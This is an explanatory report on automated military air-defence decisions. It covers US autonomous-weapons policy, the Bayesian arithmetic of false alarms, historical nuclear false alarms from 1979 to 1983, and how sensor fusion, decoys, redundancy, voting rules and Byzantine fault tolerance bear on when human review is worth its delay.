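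A prediction made with 99 percent confidence still has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. That is excellent for sorting photographs but may be intolerable for a decision that could start a war, because nobody can reverse the result. More training data doesn't necessarily help, since there is no data from future wars. Simulations can fill the gap, but their designers build in assumptions about how the enemy will fight. Automated forces could also behave like the trading programs behind sudden stock-market crashes, with two sides' machines reacting to each other faster than people can intervene.

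Simpson and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no experiment that measures fragility. They acknowledge that human commanders also fail when surprised. They discuss command of a whole theatre of war, so their argument applies less directly to a battery with one job and a minute to do it. The most useful part is their contrast with missile defence. They accept full machine control where delay is disastrous, but object to extending it to decisions where delay is merely inconvenient. They also warn that a person's approval does not remove the risk, because a confident forecast can lead commanders to take larger risks than they otherwise would.

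The opening article of *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), a journal issue from West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that relying too much on algorithmic recommendations could weaken junior leaders' initiative. If that happens, a force that automates for speed may have fewer officers able to take over when the software fails. The claim is plausible, but the article offers no measurements to support it.

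A fair way to test a request for more speed is to ask where the time goes. If an interceptor needs 40 seconds to fly and a review takes 30, shortening the review gives a real chance to fire in time. If a strike on a bridge waits six hours for an aircraft, cutting ten minutes of human review gains almost nothing and removes a chance to notice that the bridge is full of refugees.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

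The main American rule on these choices is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. As far as public sources show, the version in force is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes supervised systems that a person can stop, so a gun at level 6 counts as autonomous even with an officer beside it.

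The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify what level is appropriate. It does not require a human in the loop and, as Breaking Defense (2023) noted, does not prohibit any particular weapon. Developers must test a system under realistic conditions. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request further instructions if it can't. Operators need an interface they can readily understand, with clear ways to switch the system on and off. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case.

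The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapon systems has aimed since 2012 to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that lead to unintended engagements. The original version's list of causes, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, failures in the interaction between people and machines, lost communications, coding errors and cyber attacks. The Patriot and Vincennes accidents would fit that list. The 2023 revision made the procedure clearer without imposing major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with ethical principles and a flowchart for officials. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the revision also created a working group to support the senior reviews.

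On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wrote in July that people often confuse the existing categories. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no replacement text seems to have appeared publicly. The update's direction is uncertain, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* connected it with an earlier Pentagon order that suggested the department would reconsider previous restraints on AI. In the Senate, Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.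 The provision has no legal force unless it survives into the final act.

The 2023 directive covers weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets can fall outside it, even if officers approve nearly everything the software proposes. CSIS argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would close much of that gap. The directive also exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that protect a staffed base against sudden or saturation attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. The air base's system would probably qualify. But the exemption is meant for systems that an operator supervises, and one officer handling six tracks in 55 seconds could meaningfully supervise only one of the launches.

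## Checking sensor reports before the system acts on them

Even if the officer has time for a full review, the alarm is probably false. Attacks have a low base rate, the statistical term for how often an event occurs, so there is no attack under way for almost all the time a sensor is running. Over that time, even a very low error rate can produce more false alarms than there are attacks to detect.

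### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an attack on the base occurs in 1 of every 10,000 observation periods. Each sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of quiet periods. Over 10 million periods there would be 1,000 attacks, and one sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms in the quiet periods, so only about 9 percent of its roughly 11,000 alarms would be real.

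Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability with new evidence, gives the same answer. The odds of an attack before the alarm are 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack as during a quiet period (99 percent divided by 0.1 percent), so it multiplies the odds by 990. The odds become about 1 to 10, a 9 percent chance.

A second, independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 again, to about 98 to 1, or a 99 percent chance. But if a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a fault that hits both sensors, such as a bad software update, about 1,000 false alarms in the 10 million periods would appear on both at once. Two alarms would then mean only a 49 percent chance of an attack.

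| Evidence | Real attacks in 10 million periods | False alarms in 10 million periods | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, nothing known from a second sensor | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Two alarms, all faults independent | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Two alarms, a tenth of false alarms shared | 980 | 1,008 | 49% |
| One alarm, second sensor working but silent (faults independent) | 10 | 9,989 | 0.1% |

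Buying better sensors of the same kind can help less than reducing the proportion of false alarms they share. Halving each sensor's false-alarm rate, with a tenth of the false alarms still shared, would raise the 49 percent only to 66 percent. Keeping the original rate but cutting the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would raise the 49 percent to 90 percent.

The bottom row of the table shows that silence is evidence too, provided the silent sensor is working and could have detected the attack. If the sensor has failed, its silence leaves the chance of an attack at 9 percent. Waiting for two sensors to agree would raise the share of missed attacks from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

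All these figures depend on the base rate, which nobody knows precisely. If an observation period lasts a minute, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 means an attack about once a week. If attacks came in 1 of every 100 periods, a single alarm would mean a 91 percent chance of a real attack. Taking alarms more seriously in wartime is therefore reasonable, but a crew that merely expects an attack can do the same without good reason, as the crew of USS Vincennes did.

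### Why warning systems use two physical principles

The American missile-warning system combines satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor with radars that detect the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes this "dual phenomenology" as a fundamental part of the design. It helps because different things fool the two kinds of sensor. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified documents. A second radar of the same design might have made the same mistake, but an infrared satellite would not have detected any rocket motors.

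The system needed this check often. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 in which duty officers evaluated a possible threat to North America. None of the threats was an attack. Officers also held 3,703 routine conferences about other detections and changes to the sensors. The designers could have reduced these numbers by making the satellites less sensitive, but at the risk of missing a launch.

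A confirmed launch is not necessarily an attack. The US warning centre received data on up to 600 real launches a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them could have reached Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). More sensors could have confirmed that the missiles were real, but the officers needed to know where the missiles would land.

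Waiting for the second kind of sensor takes time. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles, while long-range radars gave about 15, so confirmation could take 10 to 15 minutes of a half-hour flight. Submarine-launched missiles left much less time. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a launch off Oregon, and the White House aide William Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

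### 1979: test data on a live system

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, displayed a simulated massive Soviet attack as if it were real. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive explains that software under test had somehow passed the simulation to the live display, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure.

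The raw sensor data exposed the error. The satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing while NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, so their officers noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. A conference of senior officers took less than six minutes to judge that the attack wasn't real.

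The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two accounts may have used different start or end points, and Brown was also trying to reassure the president. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that at least 10 fighters took off during the alert, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard.

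NORAD asked for a separate computer for testing but was told there was no money. The Air Force later built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

### 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the SAC controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

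The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. To check the lines, NORAD continuously sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. The sensors and the computers analysing their data were working correctly. NORAD had no display of what it was sending.

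Direct feeds from the satellites and some of the radars again provided the independent check. NORAD's chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (National Security Archive), records no detections by any sensor system. The false displays also did not match each other. When NORAD ran the system in the same configuration on 6 June to find the fault, SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and a backup command post's showed 2,020, according to a memo released by the National Security Archive.

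Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts recognised the 3 June error within minutes. In a State Department memo, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (1980), Bartholomew wrote that each false alarm lasted about three minutes. But the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later. The three minutes probably refer to the false display, and the longer figure to the time it took everyone to stand down. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether officers searching for the source of stray data could have handled a real attack if one had followed.

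The two senators concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had caught the error. GAO later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible, because starting bombers' engines is still far short of a nuclear strike.

NORAD changed the format of its test messages, added error checks and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. According to Brzezinski's 1980 memorandum to President Carter, the command posts also kept a secure telephone line open between them so that people could override a false warning faster. These changes would help little if every command post received only NORAD's processed version of the data, no matter how many sensors supplied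 it.

### 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported several missile launches from the United States. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up, and high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor.

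Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, did not treat the report as a real attack. He said later that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He was judging whether such an attack was plausible, and Forden describes no check by a second kind of sensor. Other accounts add that Soviet ground radars detected nothing, but the radars could not have detected missiles until the missiles rose above the horizon, many minutes after launch.

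Forden estimates that the incident probably lasted less than 10 minutes. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that 23 minutes passed before he realised nothing had happened. The shorter estimate may cover the time he took to decide, and the longer one the time he waited for proof. Either way, he had to decide before an independent measurement could show whether the warning was real.

Petrov's reasoning would have failed in 1979, when the simulated attack was as large as a real one was expected to be. It could also fail against an enemy that began with a few missiles aimed at command posts. The Soviet Union apparently launched more satellites into a different orbit to view the missile fields from a second angle. This was a good remedy for false alarms caused by sunlight, but the new satellites still relied on light from rocket motors, so they were not a substitute for radar.

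### Counting one report twice

Fusion software can turn one false alarm into several apparent confirmations. Suppose a radar at the base reports a possible missile to node 1, which passes the report to nodes 2 and 3. Node 2 adds the object to its picture and sends that picture to node 3. Node 3 now has two messages based on the same radar detection. If its software treats them as independent, it will multiply the odds by 990 twice and display a 99 percent chance of attack, when the correct figure is still 9 percent.

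The same mistake makes positions look too precise. If two independent radars each locate an object to within about 100 metres, averaging their results reduces the typical error to about 71 metres. Averaging one radar's result with a copy of that result leaves the error at 100 metres, but software that treats the copy as independent may still report 71. An interceptor could then search too small an area.

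The simplest remedy is to label every report with the sensor and time of the original measurement, and to keep the label when another node summarises or forwards the report. Node 3 can then discard the copy. Some military networks also make one unit responsible for reporting each track. When the origin of a report is unknown, engineers can use covariance intersection, which combines estimates without assuming they are independent. In the example, it would leave the error at 100 metres. However, the method gives a less precise answer than it could when the two reports really are independent.

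Even without software, people mistake repeated reports from one source for independent confirmation. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American defence intelligence distributed almost 100 reports from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whose claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories were false. A system such as Maven makes it easier to compare evidence from many sources, but an assessor still has to check how many of the sources behind a label made their own observations.

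### Decoys, false signals and corrupted data

A false-alarm rate measured in peacetime includes only accidental false alarms. An enemy can cause false alarms deliberately and time them to do the most harm, so the 0.1 percent used in the calculation may be far too low during an attack. An enemy can also hide a real weapon so that the system fails to act.

Sensors are harder to deceive when they work on different physical principles. An inflatable launcher may fool a camera but lack the heat of an engine or the radar reflection of steel. A more expensive decoy can imitate the appearance, heat and radar reflection of a real launcher. Wei and colleagues showed in the laboratory that one pattern can hide a person from recognition software on both visible-light and thermal cameras (*Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, 2023). Using both kinds of camera therefore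 gives less protection than it seems to.

There is less evidence from real forces. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that laying tyres on an aircraft's wings, as Russia had been doing with its bombers, could stop image-recognition software from identifying the aircraft. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit bombers that had tyres on their wings, but human operators helped to guide the drones, so the strikes are weak evidence of how well the software worked. Also in 2025, DARPA began a programme called SABER to test military AI against deliberate deception in realistic conditions. There seem to be no public figures for how often deception works against Maven or similar systems in the field.

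False navigation signals can mislead several sensors at once. Mobile radars and drones often get their position and time from satellites. If a false signal shifts all of them by a kilometre in the same direction, their tracks will agree but all be wrong. An airliner that receives the signal may also broadcast the wrong position and appear to have left its route. The officer at the base could then see a mistaken track and a flight record that seems to confirm it.

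Corrupted data can have the same effect. Software for two sensors may share a library of training images or a database of known aircraft, and an error there will affect both. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, uses the term integrity for protection against unauthorised or accidental changes to a system and its data. But unaltered data can still be misleading. Borja cites the Mars Polar Lander of 1999, whose software interpreted turbulence as contact with the ground and switched off the engines. The software followed its specification, so a check for altered data would have found nothing wrong.

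An enemy may disable one kind of sensor. Edelman (2026), in *The Three-Body Problem*, reports concern that Russia might detonate a nuclear weapon in space to disable satellites, including those used for early warning. A rule that requires both satellites and radars to detect an attack would then prevent any response, unless its designers had already decided how the system should respond to radar reports alone.

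### Checks to ask for and what they cost

Suppose two of the base's sensors are radars and the third is an infrared camera, which needs 10 seconds to turn towards an object and produce a usable image. An assessor could ask for the following checks, most of which add no delay during an attack.

| Check | Error it guards against | Seconds added before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Test computers cannot send data to live displays | Simulated attack, as in 1979 | 0 |
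| The officer can see each sensor's data without the fusion software | Processing or message fault, as in 1980 | 0, if the display runs alongside |
| The infrared camera checks a radar alarm | False echo or radar fault | 10 |
| Every report keeps its original sensor and time | One report counted twice | Less than 1 |
| The screen separates "working, nothing detected" from "unable to look" | Mistaking a blind sensor for a silent one | 0 |
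| Engineers log every false alarm and its cause | Shared faults hidden by an assumption of independence | 0 |

The log matters because the difference between 99 and 49 percent depends on how many false alarms the sensors share. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by its own computers and communications equipment, although its spokesmen estimated two or three a year.

The assessor should ask to see these checks work during a drill. For example, the testers could cover the camera, send the same radar report through two nodes, and see whether the officer's screen still shows one radar detection and no confirmation.

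The officer had 55 seconds before the interceptor had to leave. If the camera takes 10 seconds, she has 45 left, enough for one 30-second review. She can wait up to 25 seconds for confirmation, until second 50, before further delay cuts into her review. A shorter delay can matter more if several objects arrive together. If each review takes 27 seconds, a 2-second confirmation delay would leave each supervisor time for one review instead of two, doubling the number of supervisors needed.

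The specification should also cover the case where the camera has returned no result by second 50, perhaps because of cloud. The officer then has only a single radar alarm, with a 9 percent chance of being real. At those odds, launching makes sense only if letting a missile through would be more than about ten times as bad as firing at something harmless. That may be true over an empty firing range, where a mistake wastes only an interceptor, but not on a busy civil air route. If the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight, they can launch at the deadline and keep checking with the camera for part of the 40-second flight.

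## Deciding how many decision nodes are needed and how they vote

At second 50, two of the base's three nodes label the approaching object a missile. The system's voting rule sets how many nodes must agree before it acts. If one or two votes are enough, the system recommends a launch. If all three nodes must agree, it recommends holding fire. A designer has to choose the rule and the number of nodes together, because an extra node can make wrong actions rarer or more common, depending on the rule.

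### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how a machine could give dependable answers when every part sometimes fails. He presented the theory in lectures at the California Institute of Technology and published it in 1956. One of his examples was a memory circuit that keeps a signal alive by repeating it. If each repetition has a 1 percent chance of error, his formula gives the circuit about a 57 percent chance of holding the right value after 100 repetitions, little better than a coin toss.

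Von Neumann proposed sending the same information to three identical machines and accepting the answer at least two gave. If each machine is independently wrong 1 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time, because at least two machines would have to be wrong at once. His calculation covers yes-or-no answers. When nodes can choose between "missile", "aircraft" and "clutter", all three may give different labels, so the specification has to cover cases with no majority.

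Engineers describe the memory circuit's components as being in series, meaning that all of them must work for the circuit to work, so their reliabilities multiply. If each of the five steps in a decision chain works 99 percent of the time, the chain works about 95 percent of the time. If each step works 90 percent of the time, the chain works only 59 percent.

Components are in parallel when any one of them can do the job, so the job fails only if they all fail. If n independent components each work a fraction R of the time, at least one works a fraction 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ of the time. With nodes that each work 90 percent of the time, at least one of two works 99 percent of the time, and at least one of three works 99.9 percent of the time.

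Most systems mix the two arrangements, and they sometimes duplicate the wrong component. Suppose only one of the base's radars can guide an interceptor, and it works 95 percent of the time. With three nodes in parallel, the base can fire 94.9 percent of the time. A fourth node would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, but a second guidance radar would raise the figure to about 99.7 percent. Before paying for another node, a buyer should look for the least reliable component that has no duplicate.

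### Standby and active copies

Active copies all run at the same time, while a standby copy waits until the main one fails, as the second computer did in each SAGE direction centre. A standby arrangement must detect the failure and switch over. If the switch works 95 percent of the time, two nodes that are each available 90 percent of the time give a combined availability of about 98.6 percent, compared with 99 percent if the switch always worked. The spare can also break while idle, and the crew won't know unless they run it regularly.

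Switching to a standby node also takes time. The duty officer has 55 seconds and needs 30 for a review, so a standby node that takes more than 25 seconds to start and load the current picture leaves her too little time. Keeping the standby node running and up to date avoids most of this delay.

In a standby system, only one node at a time has the authority to order an action. With perfect switching, a three-node standby system would be available 99.9 percent of the time and would give wrong orders no more often than a single node. Three active nodes react faster to a failure, but each can give wrong orders, so the system needs a rule for combining their orders.

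### Three nodes and three rules

Suppose each node is unavailable 10 percent of the time and, when working, wrongly orders action in 1 percent of decisions. Suppose also that the nodes fail independently; if they don't, the figures below are too optimistic. In the formulas, p is the probability for a single node, which is 0.9 for availability and 0.01 for wrong orders.

| Rule | Formula for both columns | Enough nodes available to act | Wrong action, with all nodes working |
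|---|---|---|---|
| Any one node may act | 1 − (1 − p)³ | 99.9% | 2.97% |
| Two of three must agree | 3p² − 2p³ | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | p³ | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

The same formula works for both columns because the rule counts every order to act, whether right or wrong. Making it easier for correct orders to get through therefore does the same for mistaken ones. Compared with a single node, letting any one of three act cuts the time when the base cannot respond from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, but it almost triples the rate of wrong actions. If a supplier advertises three nodes and 99.9 percent availability, the buyer still needs to know the rate of wrong actions.

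Requiring all three nodes to agree reduces wrong actions to one in a million decisions, but the base would be unable to respond to 271 of every 1,000 attacks, which is more than with one node.

The wrong-action figures apply only while all three nodes are working. If one fails under the two-of-three rule, the other two must agree, and the wrong-action rate falls to 0.01 percent. Another failure would stop the system. To prevent that, a crew might let either remaining node act alone, which would raise the rate to 1.99 percent, about 67 times the normal two-of-three figure. The specification should state who may make that change.

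The availability column also doesn't account for nodes that are running but fail to recognise an attack. If each working node failed to recognise 1 percent of attacks, the system would order a launch in 99.9, 96.7 and 70.7 percent of attacks under the three rules, respectively.

Adding nodes can improve both figures at once if the voting rule changes too. With five nodes, of which three must agree, the base could act 99.1 percent of the time and would act wrongly in 0.001 percent of decisions. With four nodes, of which two must agree, the figures are 99.6 and 0.06 percent. A buyer can therefore set a limit for each error and choose the fewest nodes that meet both. If the limits were at least 99 percent availability and at most 0.1 percent wrong actions, no voting rule for three nodes would meet both, and the base would need four.

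### Matching the rule to the action

The best voting rule depends on how bad each kind of error is and how often attacks are real. Suppose that 9 percent of the objects the nodes consider are real attacks, the same share as for a single radar alarm. Moving from "any one" to "two of three" adds 27 missed actions per 1,000 attacks and removes about 29 wrong actions per 1,000 harmless objects. Since harmless objects are about ten times as common as attacks, "any one" is better only if a missed action is more than about 11 times as bad as a wrong one. "All three" is better than "two of three" only if a wrong action is more than about 80 times as bad as a missed one. "Two of three" is best between those limits, which partly explains why engineers choose it so often.

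Any one node should be able to turn a sensor towards an object. A mistake would point the base's infrared camera at the wrong patch of sky for about 10 seconds, while failing to turn it could deprive the officer of evidence she needs. The designer should limit how often one node can move the camera, or a single faulty node could keep it busy.

Jamming a drone means drowning out its control or navigation signals with radio noise. The crew can stop the jamming at once if it was a mistake, but the noise may disrupt the base's own radios or the satellite navigation of nearby airliners. A sensible rule is to require two of three nodes to agree before jamming starts. At a remote site, any one node could start jamming that stops after a few seconds unless a second node agrees.

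For firing near civilian aircraft, a rule requiring every working node to agree, with a minimum of two, would be better than one requiring all three. If all three had to agree, the base could not fire while one node was down for repairs, and an attack at that time would succeed. With a minimum of two, the base could act 97.2 percent of the time. The rate of wrong actions would be 0.0001 percent with three nodes working and 0.01 percent with two.

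However, this rule lets one working node block a correct launch. If each node wrongly held fire in 1 percent of attacks, the rule would produce an order in about 94.6 percent of attacks, compared with 96.7 percent under plain two-of-three voting. The system could refer the blocked cases to the officer, as it should with the split vote at second 50. It should not drop a node from the count during an engagement, because an enemy could then remove a dissenting vote by disabling the node that cast it.

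### "Always" and "never" in nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons are subject to the strictest form of this trade-off. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, credits his colleague Peter Feaver with the name "always/never dilemma" and writes that military commands have been asked to do the impossible. The three-node table shows the difficulty on a small scale, because no rule reaches 100 percent in one column and zero in the other.

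The American land-based missile force reduces the conflict by using different rules for delivering an order and authorising it. As Borja describes, the president's order can travel by telephone, satellite or radio, and if one launch control centre fails, another can take over its missiles. This redundancy helps the force respond when ordered. A launch also requires many separate codes, and the launch crews do not have all of them, which helps prevent a launch without an order. Extra channels do little harm if nobody can forge the order they carry. The base could likewise send each launch order over several radios and have the launcher reject any order that lacks a valid code.

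Backups can still weaken the protection against unauthorised launches. An Air Force plane can launch the missiles if an attack destroys the control centres on the ground. In normal times, those centres continuously send signals that block the plane's commands. If the signals stop, the missiles can accept the plane's commands, because the centres might have been destroyed. On 23 October 2010, a badly seated circuit card cut off all five centres at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming from their 50 missiles for just under an hour, which also stopped the blocking signals. Borja points out that the centres could not have prevented a launch if someone had reproduced and broadcast the plane's command.

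A headquarters with authority to fire has the same effect as a node that may act alone. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses a declared red line. States usually delegate this authority so that the force can still respond if an enemy kills its leaders, so the danger comes from trying to meet the "always" requirement.

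Designers have ways to prevent wrong actions without voting. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) lists isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Isolation places barriers between the detonators and any source of electricity. Incompatibility means the weapon responds only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Inoperability means heat or another hazard disables a part essential to detonation before breaking down the barriers. These measures address accidents, but the standards quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Operations* also require protection against deliberate unauthorized launches.

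Some physical protections would take too long to remove in an emergency. Maintenance crews already use pins or manual switches to keep a missile from launching while they work on it. Borja notes that leaving these in place every day would make the force safer, but teams would need minutes to hours to visit the silos and remove them. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that governments should reconsider their priorities where aims such as safety and speed conflict, because features that seemed necessary in the Cold War may now be needlessly dangerous. Someone specifying a smaller system can do the same by recording, for each action, which error matters more and by roughly how much.

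### The vote counter can fail too

Some component has to count the votes, and if there is only one, it is a single point of failure however many nodes report to it. Von Neumann observed that a machine's output can't be more reliable than the last part that produces it. He gave the error rate of a three-machine majority as e + (1 − 2e)(3w² − 2w³), where w is each machine's error rate and e is the vote counter's.

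| Vote counter's error rate | System's error rate, with nodes wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 1% | 1.03% |

In the bottom row, the base has bought three nodes and a vote counter but is slightly worse off than with a single node. The counter can reduce availability in the same way. If the counter and each node worked only 90 percent of the time, a two-of-three system could act 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a single node.

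Von Neumann also found that voting stops helping once the vote counters are wrong a sixth of the time or more. This limit is stricter than some researchers had hoped. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that his group, which had von Neumann as a consultant, tried to prove that voting could make a reliable computer from units that worked only slightly more than half the time.

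Von Neumann proposed carrying every signal on a large bundle of lines and repeating the vote throughout the machine, so that the result would not depend on one final counter. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between errors, assuming that each basic part failed in 0.5 percent of operations. He called this impractical with the technology of the time. He also admitted that his assumption of constant, independent failure rates was unrealistic.

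A designer can keep the vote counter simple enough to test completely. If each of three nodes can send "launch", "hold" or nothing, there are 27 combinations, and a tester can try them all. A counter that also ranked targets or weighed each node's confidence would have far too many possible inputs to test this way, so those tasks belong in the nodes.

The designer can also put a counter in each launcher, so that a broken one disables only that launcher. But each extra counter could also fire its launcher by mistake. If six launchers each had a counter that was wrong in 0.1 percent of decisions, at least one counter would be wrong in about 0.6 percent of them.

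### When a node sends different messages to different partners

Vote counters that all work correctly can still reach opposite decisions if a faulty node sends them different votes. Suppose two launchers each count the votes of three nodes. Node 1 votes to launch and node 2 votes to hold, both after processing their data correctly. Node 3 is faulty and sends "launch" to the first launcher and "hold" to the second. The first launcher then counts two votes to one for launching, and the second counts two to one for holding.

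Engineers call this a Byzantine fault. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which presents the problem as a story about generals surrounding a city. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and some may be traitors. The loyal generals must agree on whether to attack, whatever the traitors do. An American missile-defence command helped fund the research, and one of the paper's practical examples involves radars and missile-defence computers.

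The fault can occur without sabotage. An electrical signal may be so close to the boundary between 0 and 1 that two computers on the same wire read it differently. Two nodes may also read the same track, one just before an update and the other just after. Connecting every node to the same source therefore doesn't guarantee that they receive the same data.

The nodes can try to solve the problem by comparing messages before they send any orders. This works only if all working nodes end up with the same version of each vote. If the node that cast the vote is working, that version must be the one it sent.

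Three nodes cannot always agree on an order if one is faulty and the messages carry no signatures. Suppose node 2 receives "launch" from node 1, while node 3 reports that node 1 sent it "hold". Node 1 may have sent conflicting messages, or node 3 may have misreported node 1's message. Node 2 receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which node is faulty.

If node 3 is faulty, node 2 must accept "launch", because that is what a working node sent. Node 2 can't tell whether node 1 or node 3 is faulty, so it must accept "launch" in both cases. By the same reasoning, node 3 must accept "hold" whenever node 1 sends it "hold". A faulty node 1 can therefore send "launch" to node 2 and "hold" to node 3, leaving two working nodes with opposite versions of its vote. Treating every disagreement as "hold" doesn't solve the problem, because a faulty node 3 could then make node 2 ignore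 a correct launch order. Lamport and colleagues warned that informal arguments like this one often mislead, and referred readers to a formal proof.

### Why four nodes are enough for one fault

Four nodes can solve the same problem in two rounds of messages. In the first round, node 1 sends its vote to the other three. In the second, each of those three forwards what it received to the other two. Each then has three reports of node 1's vote and uses the majority.

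If node 4 is faulty and node 1 voted "launch", node 2 receives "launch" from both node 1 and node 3, which outvote a false report from node 4. If node 1 is faulty and sent "launch" to two nodes and "hold" to the third, all three exchange what they received and find the same majority for "launch". The nodes repeat this procedure for each node's vote. The working nodes then have identical sets of votes and reach the same decision, so each launcher can follow the order that most nodes send.

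Tolerating f faulty nodes requires at least 3f + 1 nodes. The proof uses the three-node result. If six nodes could tolerate two faults, then three computers, each simulating two of those nodes, could tolerate the failure of one computer. Three computers can't do that, so tolerating two faults requires at least seven nodes. Lamport and colleagues showed that the same minimum applies even if the nodes only need to agree on an approximate time to act.

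The Byzantine method prevents the launchers from acting on different results, but it doesn't ensure that the result is correct. When nodes 1 and 2 disagree about the object, a third node that consistently sends the wrong vote still decides the result, and every launcher will act on that result.

### What signatures change

A digital signature is data attached to a message that lets anyone check who sent it and whether it has been altered. With signatures, node 3 can no longer misreport node 1's vote, because it can't produce node 1's signature. If node 1 signs "launch" for one partner and "hold" for the other, nodes 2 and 3 exchange the signed messages and both have proof that node 1 is faulty. They can then apply the same default, such as "hold". Three nodes are then enough to agree on each vote despite one fault, so a base that already has three would probably do better to add signatures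 than to buy a fourth node for this purpose.

Signatures protect the nodes only while the signing keys stay secret. An enemy who controls a node can also sign false votes with that node's key. Because a signature remains valid after the situation has changed, a faulty or hostile computer could resend a launch order from an earlier engagement. Lamport and colleagues recommended giving each message a sequence number so that the receiver can reject repeats.

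### The cost in messages and delay

The original unsigned method requires f + 1 rounds of messages, and the number of messages grows very quickly.

| Faulty nodes tolerated | Nodes needed | Rounds | Messages to share one node's vote | Messages to share every node's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 | 1,092 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 | 36,090 |

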